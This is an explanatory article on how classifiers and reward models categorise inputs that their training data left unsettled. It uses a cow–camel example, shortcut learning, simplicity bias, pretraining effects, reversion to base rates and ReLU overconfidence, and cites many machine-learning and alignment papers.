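# How classifiers and reward models categorise inputs that their training did not settle

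## What training data leaves open about a category

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, such as photographs into "cow" and "camel" or e-mails into "spam" and "not spam". An algorithm, rather than a person, produces its membership criterion, the rule that decides whether something belongs to a category, by fitting the program to examples that people have labelled. The program then applies this rule to every later input. The examples cannot cover everything, so they leave some memberships open, but the program still assigns those inputs to a category. Reward models, which score the responses of chatbots and other AI systems, must likewise score responses in styles that no human rater ever compared. Anyone who builds, audits or relies on such a model needs to know which inputs its training did not settle and how the model will categorise or score them.

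### Classifiers and reward models

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the standard description of how a neural network, today's usual kind of classifier, reaches its answer. The body of the network turns the input into a list of numbers, its features. No person chooses these features; training shapes them into whatever helps to tell the training categories apart. A last layer combines the features into one number per category, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

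p(category k) = exp(logit k) / (sum of exp(logit) over all categories)

With a logit of 2 for "cow" and 0 for "camel", the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and the network outputs "cow". The inputs on which two categories tie for first place form the decision boundary between them. That boundary runs through the whole input space, including regions with no training examples. The probabilities of the known categories add up to one, so the network cannot assign any probability to "neither".

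A reward model has a single output, a score r. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training adjusts r until the formula

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

matches their choices as well as it can. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 2 gives 0.88, the same figure as before, because a softmax over two categories is a sigmoid of the difference between their logits. Only differences count, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and a score by itself does not tell anyone whether a response is good. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed building AI systems in two parts on this basis: learn a reward function from people's feedback, then train another model, the policy, to earn a high reward.

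An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, for instance the same farms, cameras and seasons in the same proportions. Otherwise it is out-of-distribution (OOD). Li and colleagues distinguish two ways an input can be OOD. Under covariate shift, the input belongs to a known category but differs from the training examples of it, as when a character is typed and the training examples were handwritten. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a category that was not in the training data.

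An input is underdetermined when criteria that fit the training labels equally well give different answers on it. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input can fail to meet this condition. A cow on grass in heavy rain may be OOD for a classifier trained on dry days, yet a rule about animals and a rule about grass both make it a cow. An in-distribution input can also be underdetermined. If one cow in ten thousand stands on sand, a picture of such a cow is in-distribution but will probably be missing from a sample of a thousand, and the two rules disagree on it.

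### Five hundred cows and five hundred camels

Suppose a training set holds 500 photographs of cows, all on grass, and 500 photographs of camels, all on sand. The example adapts a thought experiment by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, where most of the cows, though not all, stand in green pastures. Reduce each photograph to two yes-or-no features, the animal and the ground. Four kinds of picture are then possible, and the training set labels two of them. Four rules fit:

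| Rule for "cow" | Cow on grass (labelled) | Camel on sand (labelled) | Cow on sand | Camel on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal: it has a cow's shape | cow | camel | cow | camel |
| Ground: it stands on grass | cow | camel | camel | cow |
| Both: cow's shape and grass | cow | camel | camel | camel |
| Either: cow's shape or grass | cow | camel | cow | cow |

All four correctly classify the thousand photographs. Another fifty thousand pictures of the same two kinds would not rule out any of them, but one labelled picture of a cow on sand would rule out two.

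With k binary features there are 2^k kinds of picture. If m of them carry labels, 2^(2^k − m) rules fit those labels, because each unlabelled kind can go either way. With two labelled kinds, three features leave 64 rules, four leave 16,384, and ten leave 2^1022, a number with 308 digits. Exactly half of these rules classify any given unlabelled kind as "cow", so if every rule counts equally, the labels carry no information about the kinds they do not include. A classifier that generalises must therefore favour some rules over others, and that preference must come from its architecture, its training algorithm, or earlier training data. If we knew that just one of the ten features decides the category, and the two labelled kinds differed in all ten, only ten rules would remain, and four more well-chosen labels would identify the right one.

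*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports that a commercial image-recognition service labelled a photograph of a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For two photographs of cows by the sea, "cow" was not among the top five labels, and the closest label was "mammal". Camels present a similar problem. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports that CIFAR-100, a widely used set of small labelled images, often pictures camels in the desert.

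The ground in these pictures is a shortcut feature, one that predicts the label in training but is not part of the intended criterion. Researchers who study shortcuts often leave some exceptions in the training data. In a benchmark from *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025), 90% of the companion dogs appear on snow and 10% in jungle, with the proportions reversed for working dogs. These labels settle which rule is correct, because a rule about the background gets 10% of the training pictures wrong and a rule about the dog gets none wrong. A classifier that still follows the background has failed to use evidence in its training data. The strict cow–camel case provides no such evidence, so even a perfect learner would have to guess or ask. Both kinds of failure look the same in the classifier's output, as when a classifier in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes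 Spurious Correlations* (2025) mistook a land bird photographed against water for a waterbird.

The same ambiguity arises in reward models. If the preferred response in every pair the raters compared was both more accurate and longer, a score that tracks accuracy and a score that tracks length would both fit their choices. Like the cow on sand, a comparison between a short, accurate response and a long, inaccurate one is a case the training data doesn't settle.

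### Three kinds of novel input

People recognise a cow on sand because their concept of a cow covers it, even though the training labels leave the case open. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2016 talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, describes a subtler case. A classifier learns "cat" from pictures of house cats and dogs, and then receives a picture of a wild cat. Most people know that wild cats are cats, but no one could infer this from the training set alone. A further label from someone who has the concept resolves the case.

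When a cat–dog classifier is shown an aeroplane, neither available answer is correct. The softmax still divides all the probability between "cat" and "dog", though not necessarily evenly. Li and colleagues point out that training a network only to separate cats from dogs does not require it to learn what distinguishes both from aircraft. If the aeroplane shares the features that distinguish one animal from the other, the network may misclassify it with high confidence. The designer has to add a category or let the system abstain from assigning one, because labelling more cats and dogs does not add a correct answer.

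Some inputs have no definite category even under people's own concept. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), a study of the mistakes that remain on the ImageNet photograph collection, takes its title from one. Somebody can label the half-baked ring, but the label records a decision, and another labeller may decide differently with equal justification. Other odd-looking examples do have a definite category. The same study counts puppies of a dog breed among its "unusual border cases", but anyone who knows a puppy's parents knows its breed, so the puppies are the same kind of case as the wild cat.

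A deployed classifier can meet more than one kind of unsettled input at once. Biologists use camera traps, which take a picture when an animal passes, and would like to train a classifier in one region and use it in another. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) reports that accuracy sometimes falls "catastrophically" in the new region, both because the backgrounds change and because species appear that the classifier has never seen. A single accuracy figure for the new region doesn't show how much of the loss comes from each cause. That matters because the classifier needs more pictures of known species to handle new backgrounds, but new categories to handle new species.

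### Inductive ambiguity and the story of the tanks

In 2014 Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI listed "ambiguity identification" as an open problem in the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*. The task is to find the dimensions that a training set neglects and to question the operators about them. In 2016 Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues made it a separate research topic, "inductive ambiguity identification", in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They asked how to train a system to notice and report inputs whose classification is "highly under-determined from the training data".

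MIRI's interest came from a plan to teach AI systems human values by example. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines a training set that rates happy people highly and needless suffering poorly. The simplest generalisation may be that human-shaped things which proclaim happiness are valuable, which would include cheap animatronic dolls. Few trainers would think to add a doll with a low rating. Soares also argues that a system that merely listed every open dimension would be little help. It might spend a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about elevation, and only ask whether brains are necessary long after the programmers had lost interest. The ten-feature calculation supports his point, since it leaves nearly everything open and very little of that matters. One way to narrow the search is to compare rival classifiers, as in KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning,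 a framework from 2008.

The usual illustration is a story about tanks, which Taylor et al. and Soares both retell from a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus. The US Army trains a neural network to tell pictures of woods with half-hidden tanks from pictures of the same woods without them. The network does well even on pictures held back from training, then fails completely on a new batch. The photographer had taken the tank pictures on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy day, and the network had learned to tell sunny pictures from cloudy ones.

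The events in the tank story probably never happened. The retellings differ from the article they cite. Soares puts the tanks under cloud and the empty woods in sunshine, while in Taylor and colleagues' version the network has to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. Jeff Kaufman, in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), noticed that the Dreyfus article calls the story a "legend", and that Hubert Dreyfus dropped the word when he repeated the story in a book the same year. The essayist Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected versions from several decades that differ in the decade, the army, the kind of photograph and the telltale feature. None of them leads back to a primary source.

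Gwern found a real project by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published a system for recognising tanks in aerial photographs in 1964. Their paper mentions no such failure, and the group's preliminary work had already used an image operation that removes absolute brightness. Gwern also found a likely source for the story. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk about half a century earlier and suggesting afterwards that the network presented there was only distinguishing bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have established whether he was right. Gwern conjectures that the talk was about Kanal and Randall's system, but his conclusion that the story is an urban legend does not depend on this.

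A better example comes from the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, whose account Gwern reproduces. His project photographed 54 classes of insect in alcohol. Student workers photographed one class at a time, and the bubbles that formed in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a saliency map, which marks the pixels that influenced the output, showed that it was using the bubbles rather than the insects.

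Gwern thinks the tank story exaggerates the danger. Modern training sets come from many photographers, and training routines brighten and darken pictures at random, so a network that detects only brightness is now unlikely. He cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros in which a car classifier's accuracy fell from 57% to 36% when moved from one image collection to another, a serious loss but well short of collapse. He makes a fair point about how often training produces the worst available rule, but he doesn't address which rules the labels permit.

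### Ordinary error and open questions

A classifier also makes mistakes on familiar kinds of input, and statistics has a well-developed theory of these mistakes. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that the theory's central quantity is the gap between a model's error on its training examples and its expected error over the whole distribution they came from. The model may have memorised accidents of a small sample, or it may underfit and miss real structure. Sometimes the chosen family of models contains no correct rule, and then even infinite data would not help. Developers estimate error on familiar kinds of input with a held-out test set, drawn from the same source as the training examples but not used in training.

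That procedure gives no warning of the problem with the cow on sand. If the thousand photographs are split at random, both parts contain only cows on grass and camels on sand, so all four rules score 100% on the test. The family of models may well include the intended rule, but the data do not single it out. Arjovsky and colleagues object to shuffling examples before the split for a related reason. Shuffling discards the differences between places, times and photographers that would show which regularities are stable.

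Statisticians have long known that many models can fit the same data about equally well. In machine learning, this is called underspecification. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many distinct predictors that are indistinguishable on in-distribution tests but differ in deployment. Researchers cannot use held-out accuracy to choose between these predictors, so D'Amour and colleagues want to use stress tests to decide which ones to trust. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) takes up their argument.

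An image classifier can make far more errors in places it wasn't trained on. In the 2018 study, Beery, Van Horn and Perona trained a network on camera-trap pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19.06% of the animal pictures taken at those sites on other days, and 41.04% of those taken at nine new sites. The new sites were in the same region, and their overall mix of species was similar. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at the new sites was still more than double, so the wider scenery cannot have been the only cause. The networks date from 2018, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones, though *WildIng* (2026) still uses the pictures to test how well classifiers work in new places.

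Mistakes on inputs that training did not settle can be systematic. In *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark of generated dog pictures, the classifier mistook bulldogs for whichever breeds had appeared most often in training against the same background. Dachshunds on snow tended to be classified as Labradors, the breed shown most often on snow in training. Every breed had the same number of pictures, so the classifier was not simply favouring a more common label. Errors like these do not average out over many inputs, because every dachshund on snow is likely to be misclassified in the same way.

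Such a rule may not lower a classifier's score on the usual test. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) describes ImageNet classifiers that label a picture of a bird feeder "hummingbird" when there is no bird in it, and even when there are bees on the feeder. The score stays high as long as most feeders in the test set appear with hummingbirds. The Dreyfuses remarked that in such cases one could equally well say the network had "all along been acting on a different definition". The training labels don't contradict that definition, so the correction has to come from another source.

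## Predicting where a classifier will put a novel input

At least four rules fit the cow–camel labels, and a trained classifier has to apply one of them to the cow on sand. If the classifier has only two features, we can work out which rule it will apply with one line of arithmetic. The same arithmetic gives a first guess for much larger networks, though experiments on them have shown that it needs several corrections.

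### A worked linear case

Code the animal's shape as +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the ground as +2 for grass and −2 for sand. The larger numbers for the ground represent a feature that stands out more in the input, as a background that fills most of a photograph may do. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results:

logit = w₁ × shape + w₂ × ground

A sigmoid turns the logit into the probability of "cow". Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For a cow on grass, with features (1, 2), that direction is (1, 2). A camel on sand has features (−1, −2) and its logit should be lower, so the direction is the negative of its features, which is again (1, 2). Weights that start at zero therefore stay proportional to (1, 2) throughout training.

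This is also the max-margin direction, the one whose decision boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, cite proofs that linear networks converge to it whenever a straight boundary separates the two classes. With weights of exactly (1, 2), the classifier gives these answers:

| Picture | Shape | Ground | Logit | Output |
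|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass (as in training) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 99.3% cow |
| Cow on sand | 1 | −2 | −3 | 95% camel |
| Camel on grass | −1 | 2 | 3 | 95% cow |
| Aeroplane over grass | 0 | 2 | 4 | 98% cow |
| Cow in front of a plain wall | 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% cow |
| Neither feature present | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% cow |

When the two cues conflict, the classifier follows the one that contributes more to the score. The cow on sand gets +1 for its shape and −4 for the ground, so the classifier in effect classifies it by the ground. The labels fit the shape rule equally well. If we swapped the codes, so that shape was ±2 and ground ±1, the same training would lead the classifier to label the cow on sand a cow, with the same 95% confidence.

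A classifier confidently labels an input unlike its training examples if the input shares a cue with a category. Grass is the only cue the aeroplane picture shares with the cow pictures, yet the classifier gives the aeroplane a higher probability of being a cow than it gives the real cow in front of the wall. An input with no cues gets a probability of 50%, which is also the base rate here because half the training pictures show cows. Many classifiers add a constant, called a bias, to the logit, so they can give such an input a different probability.

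The training labels do not fix the size of the weights. Doubling the weights to (2, 4) fits the labels even better and raises the classifier's confidence that the cow on sand is a camel from 95% to 99.8%, without any new evidence about cows. Longer training therefore raises confidence on novel pictures as well as familiar ones, so the 95% depends partly on when training stopped.

### Which fitting rule training selects

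In a real network, training sets the codes as well as the weights, so predicting the answer means predicting which features will become strong.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy task in which a small network was trained to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons in the other two corners. The network could therefore separate them by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned the position rule, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved to other corners. A convolutional network could not have learned that rule because it applies the same filters at every place in an image, so the architecture can exclude a rule before training begins.

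The same article popularised the name "shortcut learning" for rules that pass the usual tests but fail under new conditions. In one of its examples, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could then make a reasonable guess from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

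Shah and colleagues proposed that, in general, a network relies on the feature that needs the simplest decision boundary, a tendency known as simplicity bias. They measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. In their best-known experiment, each image is a handwritten digit stacked on a small photograph, with zeros always above cars and ones always above trucks. Both halves predict the label, but the digits are much easier to separate than the vehicles.

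To find out which half of each picture a trained network used, the experimenters shuffled one half among the pictures, so that it no longer matched the label. In all four standard architectures they tried, shuffling the photographs barely changed the outputs, even the size of the logits, while shuffling the digits scrambled the logits completely. The networks would therefore classify a picture that paired a zero with a truck as a car. GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs to learn from, so the networks could have used the photographs but did not.

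The preference persisted when the simple feature was right only 95% of the time and several complex features were always right. Small networks still relied on the simple feature, so they made avoidable errors on about 5% of familiar data. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks did not help much, because every network relied on the simplest feature. Agreement among such networks is therefore weak evidence that they have found the intended rule.

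These results come from purpose-built data, which Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attribute to the lack of a general and rigorous definition of a "feature". The features in a stacked picture are easy to separate, but in a photograph of a cow it is much less clear what counts as one feature, or how many straight pieces "cow-shaped" would need. The theory alone therefore does not predict where a classifier will put a novel photograph.

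The preference for simpler features can also depend on the network's design. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) repeats the stacked-picture experiment and changes only the activation function, the non-linear step that each unit applies to its input. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the networks mostly used the digits. With activation functions learned for the purpose, the preference moved towards either half of the picture. A prediction made for one design may therefore fail for another.

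A simple rule can also be the intended one. In experiments with CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) found that fine-tuned models with a stronger simplicity bias did better on out-of-distribution pictures. They did worse against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input to mislead a classifier. Simplicity bias does harm when the shortcut is simpler than the intended criterion, and someone has to judge case by case whether it is.

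How often a feature appears in the training data also matters. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse training sets in which a shortcut covers most examples and a minority contradict it. They split a network's output into component functions, each with an eigenvalue λ. During training, the remaining error along a component shrinks in proportion to exp(−ηλt), where t is the training time and η the learning rate, so the network learns components with a large λ first. They prove that, for linear networks and clustered data, larger clusters produce larger eigenvalues. The network learns the shortcut first because more of the training examples share it.

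One might expect the rest to catch up with enough training. Their second result shows when it does not. Suppose the clusters lie in perpendicular directions, each centred at distance 1 from the origin, and training minimises the squared error. The final weight on a cluster's direction then has the size

π / (V + π)

where π is the cluster's share of the data and V is the average variance within clusters. Take two large clusters with 47.5% of the data each and two small ones with 2.5% each. If V is 1, the weights are 0.32 and 0.02, a ratio of 13 to 1. If V is 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.71, and the small clusters have nearly caught up. Real pictures of one kind vary a great deal, which puts them nearer the first case. Lim and colleagues found the same pattern in tests on larger networks, including some on photographs.

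In the strict cow–camel case, no training examples contradict the shortcut. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a result for a case close to this. The true rule is an exclusive-or, which depends on whether two inputs differ and is harder to learn than a rule about one input. When the shortcut's correlation with the label is as strong as it can be, the shortcut inevitably dominates, because it competes with the true feature during training and eventually suppresses it.

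Researchers still dispute what makes one visual cue stronger than another. The usual test, known as cue conflict, uses pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another. Geirhos and colleagues describe a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks labelled "elephant", and they conclude that such networks depend strongly on texture and largely ignore overall shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports that a standard ImageNet network scored 0.77 for texture on the usual test but only 0.49 on a redesigned one. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) rejects the older conclusion in its title. Because the literature no longer gives a dependable answer, someone who wants to know whether a particular classifier will follow texture should test it on pictures from its own task.

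### What pretraining changes

Most developers now start from a pretrained model, one already trained on a large general dataset, instead of from random weights. They then fine-tune it on their own labels. The linear case shows how starting from a pretrained model can change where the classifier puts a novel input.

Suppose pretraining left the weights at (2, −1), which favours shape. Fine-tuning on the cow–camel pictures adds only multiples of (1, 2). After one such addition, the weights are (3, 1). A training cow has a logit of 5, while the cow on sand has a logit of 1, so the classifier gives it a 73% probability of being a cow. After a second addition, the weights are (4, 3) and the training cow's logit is 10, but the classifier now gives the cow on sand an 88% probability of being a camel. Longer fine-tuning outweighed the preference for shape, even though the labels never contradicted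 it. In this example, the answer flips when the classifier's confidence on its training pictures reaches about 99.9%, a level that many classifiers exceed.

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, prove a related theorem about linear classifiers. If the fine-tuning inputs vary only in certain directions, the fine-tuning data fully determine the weights along those directions, and the weights along all other directions keep their starting values. Pretraining can therefore help only with inputs that differ from the fine-tuning data in some new direction. The theorem assumes that some finite set of weights minimises the loss. In the strict cow–camel example above, larger weights always fit the data better, so the assumption fails and the effect of pretraining fades.

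Their experiments support the distinction. They measured how much more accurate a pretrained model was on shifted data than expected for models trained from scratch with the same accuracy on ordinary data. In one test, they tinted the training pictures so that the tint predicted the label, then used test pictures in which it no longer did. Only the combinations of tint and label were new, and pretraining gave almost no advantage. It gave a substantial advantage when they turned the test pictures upside down, an orientation absent from the training pictures. Among 55 pretrained models tested on ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs much like the original ImageNet, the largest advantage was 1.80 percentage points, although some of the models had been pretrained on two billion images with text.

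Whether pretraining helps with the cow on sand thus depends on whether the fine-tuning data include such cows. If one cow in ten stood on sand, the data already cover the combination, and a classifier that still relies on the ground will probably continue to do so. If no cow did, the pretrained features may determine how the classifier labels the image. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also found that the choice of fine-tuning examples can matter more than their number. A pretrained model fine-tuned on 64 carefully balanced examples of hair colour was more robust than one fine-tuned on the whole of CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs in which most blond people are women.

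Later studies mostly find that pretraining helps only partly. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* reports that networks trained from scratch depended more on colour and texture than pretrained ones did. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025), feature layers trained on data without the shortcut pushed the final layers towards the intended features, although such models made more errors on fully skewed datasets. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) makes a preliminary comparison, on the CelebA dataset alone, between a pretrained network and a generative classifier, which learns what each category's inputs look like and picks the category that makes the input most probable. Pretraining helped the ordinary network but did not significantly close the gap with the generative classifier, even though the pretrained network had seen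 1.2 million more labelled pictures.

Very broad pretraining has not removed shortcuts either. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about images, all from mid-2025 or earlier, on 124 kinds of misleading correlation. The best model answered 37.1% of the questions correctly. The researchers had built the test from mistakes that such correlations caused in one model, GPT-4o. The low score therefore shows that different models share the same shortcuts, but it is weak evidence of how often they go wrong in ordinary use. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples of such correlations raised accuracy to 78.4%, including on kinds of correlation that the training examples did not cover.

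### Whether capable learners arrive at human categories

If pretrained features sometimes favour the animal over the ground, a sufficiently capable model might always do so. AI safety researchers have debated a general form of this idea for almost two decades.

In his 2008 essay "Magical Categories", Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, criticised a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard that machines learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then work to bring it about. Yudkowsky objected that tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces might fit the learned category as well as happy people do. On his account, the category seems simple to people because they reject the molecular smiles at once, but they draw on many unstated values whenever they apply it, and a few examples do not convey those values. More intelligence would not help a system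 find the category's boundary if nothing in its training indicated where it lies.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has defended a more hopeful view, which he calls natural abstractions. Most details of a physical thing have no effect on anything far away from it, and a short summary captures what does. A tyre's pressure matters to the driver, but the exact position of each molecule in it does not. Wentworth hypothesises that the world largely determines these summaries, so very different learners, including people and neural networks, will arrive at roughly the same ones. If "cow" is such a summary, a model that has learned enough about the world will have a feature for it before anyone supplies a label.

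The two positions conflict less than they appear to. A cow's body stays together as it walks from grass to sand, so the category "cow" helps any observer to predict many other things. The category "a state of affairs that people would value" may have no such use outside human judgement. Someone could therefore accept that "cow" is a natural abstraction and still share Yudkowsky's worry about happiness. The disagreement is about how many of the categories that matter are like "cow".

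In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even when they differ in design or when one learns from images and another from text. To measure this convergence, researchers commonly give two models the same set of items, find each item's nearest neighbours in each model's features, and count the overlap. If four of an item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, its score is 0.4. Huh and colleagues found that this overlap rises as models become more capable.

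Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the measured similarity between networks may be an artefact of size, because deeper and wider networks get higher similarity scores even without a real correspondence. They estimated this inflation by repeatedly shuffling the item pairings and recording the scores that arose by chance. After they corrected for it, convergence in the overall geometry of the features largely disappeared. Agreement about which items are neighbours remained, even across different kinds of data, but agreement about the distances between neighbours did not.

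That correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that it can remove the overall convergence because of how it treats the best-matching pair of layers, and they consider the question open. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that researchers disagree about what the models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that some of the apparent agreement may reflect spurious correlations the models share. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the measures that survived the correction also compare different things from those that did not, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

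Even full convergence between two models would not settle how a classifier labels the cow on sand. Both models could give the picture exactly the same nearest neighbours, but those could be other cows or other beaches, and if both learned from the same kind of holiday photographs, they may be beaches. A capable model surely has separate features for cows and for beaches, but the final layer still has to weight them, and the cow–camel labels allow either weighting. Convergence makes it more likely that the network has a feature for the intended category, but it doesn't show whether the classifier uses that feature.

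### Reversion to the training average

The novel inputs so far have combined familiar parts in new ways. Others, such as a photograph obscured by noise, are further from anything in the training set. The linear classifier's confidence on these inputs depends on whether novelty makes their features larger or smaller. Multiplying a training cow's features by ten raises its logit from 5 to 50, which makes the classifier almost certain. Shrinking them to a tenth lowers the logit to 0.5 and the probability of "cow" to 62%.

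Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs became less like the training data, the networks' predictions usually moved towards a single constant. This constant was close to what they call the optimal constant solution, which is the best prediction a model can make without using its input. For an ordinary classifier, that solution is the proportions of the categories in the training set. For a model that predicts a number and minimises the squared error, it is the average of the values the model was trained to predict.

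They trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews, and tested them on shifted data, such as sketches instead of photographs. To measure the shift, they trained a simple second classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. The more easily it could do so, the closer the first network's predictions were to the constant. The trend appeared with three loss functions and with both convolutional networks and transformers, the architecture behind most language models. These results are averages over whole datasets, and a single input may not follow the trend.

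Their explanation is that the signal from an unfamiliar input shrinks as it passes through the network. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and after training these matrices respond mainly to the few directions in which training inputs vary. The linear classifier also fails to respond to some directions. Its weights of (1, 2) give a logit of exactly 0 to an input with features (2, −1), even if that input is strongly cow-shaped. An unfamiliar input lies partly in directions that a layer barely responds to, so some of the signal is lost at each layer. By the last layers, little remains except the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. Kang and colleagues measured this shrinking on rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches. They also computed the output that the biases produce alone and found it close to the optimal constant solution.

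The biases need not match the training average. In a simplified network, the final bias provably depends only on the training examples nearest the decision boundary. It matches the overall label proportions if those examples have the same mix of labels as the rest.

Reversion to the constant can easily be mistaken for caution when the training classes are balanced. If the training set has 500 cows and 500 camels, the constant is 50% for each, and the prediction appears suitably uncertain. If it has 900 cows and 100 camels, the constant is 90% cow, so the network labels a picture "cow" with apparently fair confidence even when it can detect nothing in it.

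Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. In the first, images of digits that an algorithm had altered to mislead the network produced larger features than ordinary digits did, and predictions further from the constant. The second came from a network that estimates a person's age from a photograph. Blurring the faces moved its estimates towards the average, as expected, but adding impulse noise, which scatters stray pixels over the image, moved them away from the average, towards old age. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noise, like the grass in the aeroplane example, supplied a cue that the network already associated with an answer.

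If predictions tend towards a known constant, a designer can choose what that constant recommends. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action, with +1 for naming the right category, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common categories, the average reward for naming any one of them is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

A network that has reverted to the averages predicts a reward of −3.5 for every category and 0 for abstaining, so it abstains. On familiar inputs, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the chance of being right exceeds 80%. In tests on four datasets, this network abstained more often as the inputs became less familiar. A standard classifier given the same choice never abstained, because abstaining is never the correct label for a training example. The two earned similar rewards on familiar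 inputs, and the gap between them widened as the inputs became less familiar. Kang and colleagues do not claim that their design beats the best existing methods of abstention.

Whether the design works depends on the base rates. With 900 cows and 100 camels, the average reward for answering "cow" is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5, which is better than abstaining, so a network that had reverted would answer "cow" every time. A penalty of 10 for wrong answers would lower the average to −0.1, and the network would abstain again. Anyone who copies the design should first calculate this average for the most common category.

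### Confidence that grows with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), by contrast, proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that networks with ReLU units assign a probability of almost 1 to some category when an input is far enough from the data in nearly any direction.

The proof uses the fact that such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, within each of which every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Multiplying any input x by a growing number α eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves, because there are finitely many regions. From then on, the difference between any two logits changes linearly with α. Unless two categories have identical weights in that region, one logit's lead over the others grows without limit, and its softmax probability approaches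 1.

Rescaling the logits to reduce overconfidence does not stop a ReLU network from growing more confident as inputs move away from the training data, because the differences between the logits still grow. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, an older design whose outputs depend on the distance to stored training examples. Far from all of those examples, every output approaches zero and the probabilities become equal. The growing confidence therefore comes from the ReLU architecture, and other classifiers need not share it.

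The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel brightness is bounded, so Hein and colleagues also tested actual images. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, had an average confidence of 0.95 on new photographs of the same kind. Its average confidence was 0.80 on pictures of house numbers, 0.74 on classrooms and 0.83 on smoothed noise, where complete uncertainty would be 0.10. Confidence fell on unfamiliar images, as Kang and colleagues' account predicts, and OOD scores based on confidence use that fall. However, confidence remained far above the constant. When Hein and colleagues searched near noise images for inputs that the network would classify confidently, they found near-certain classifications every time.

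Hein and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by training the network to be unsure about noise. The stronger of their two methods lowered confidence from 0.83 to 0.10 on noise and from 0.80 to 0.26 on photographs of house numbers, but confidence on photographs of classrooms barely moved from 0.74. They observe that confidence is harder to lower on images whose structure is closer to that of the training photographs.

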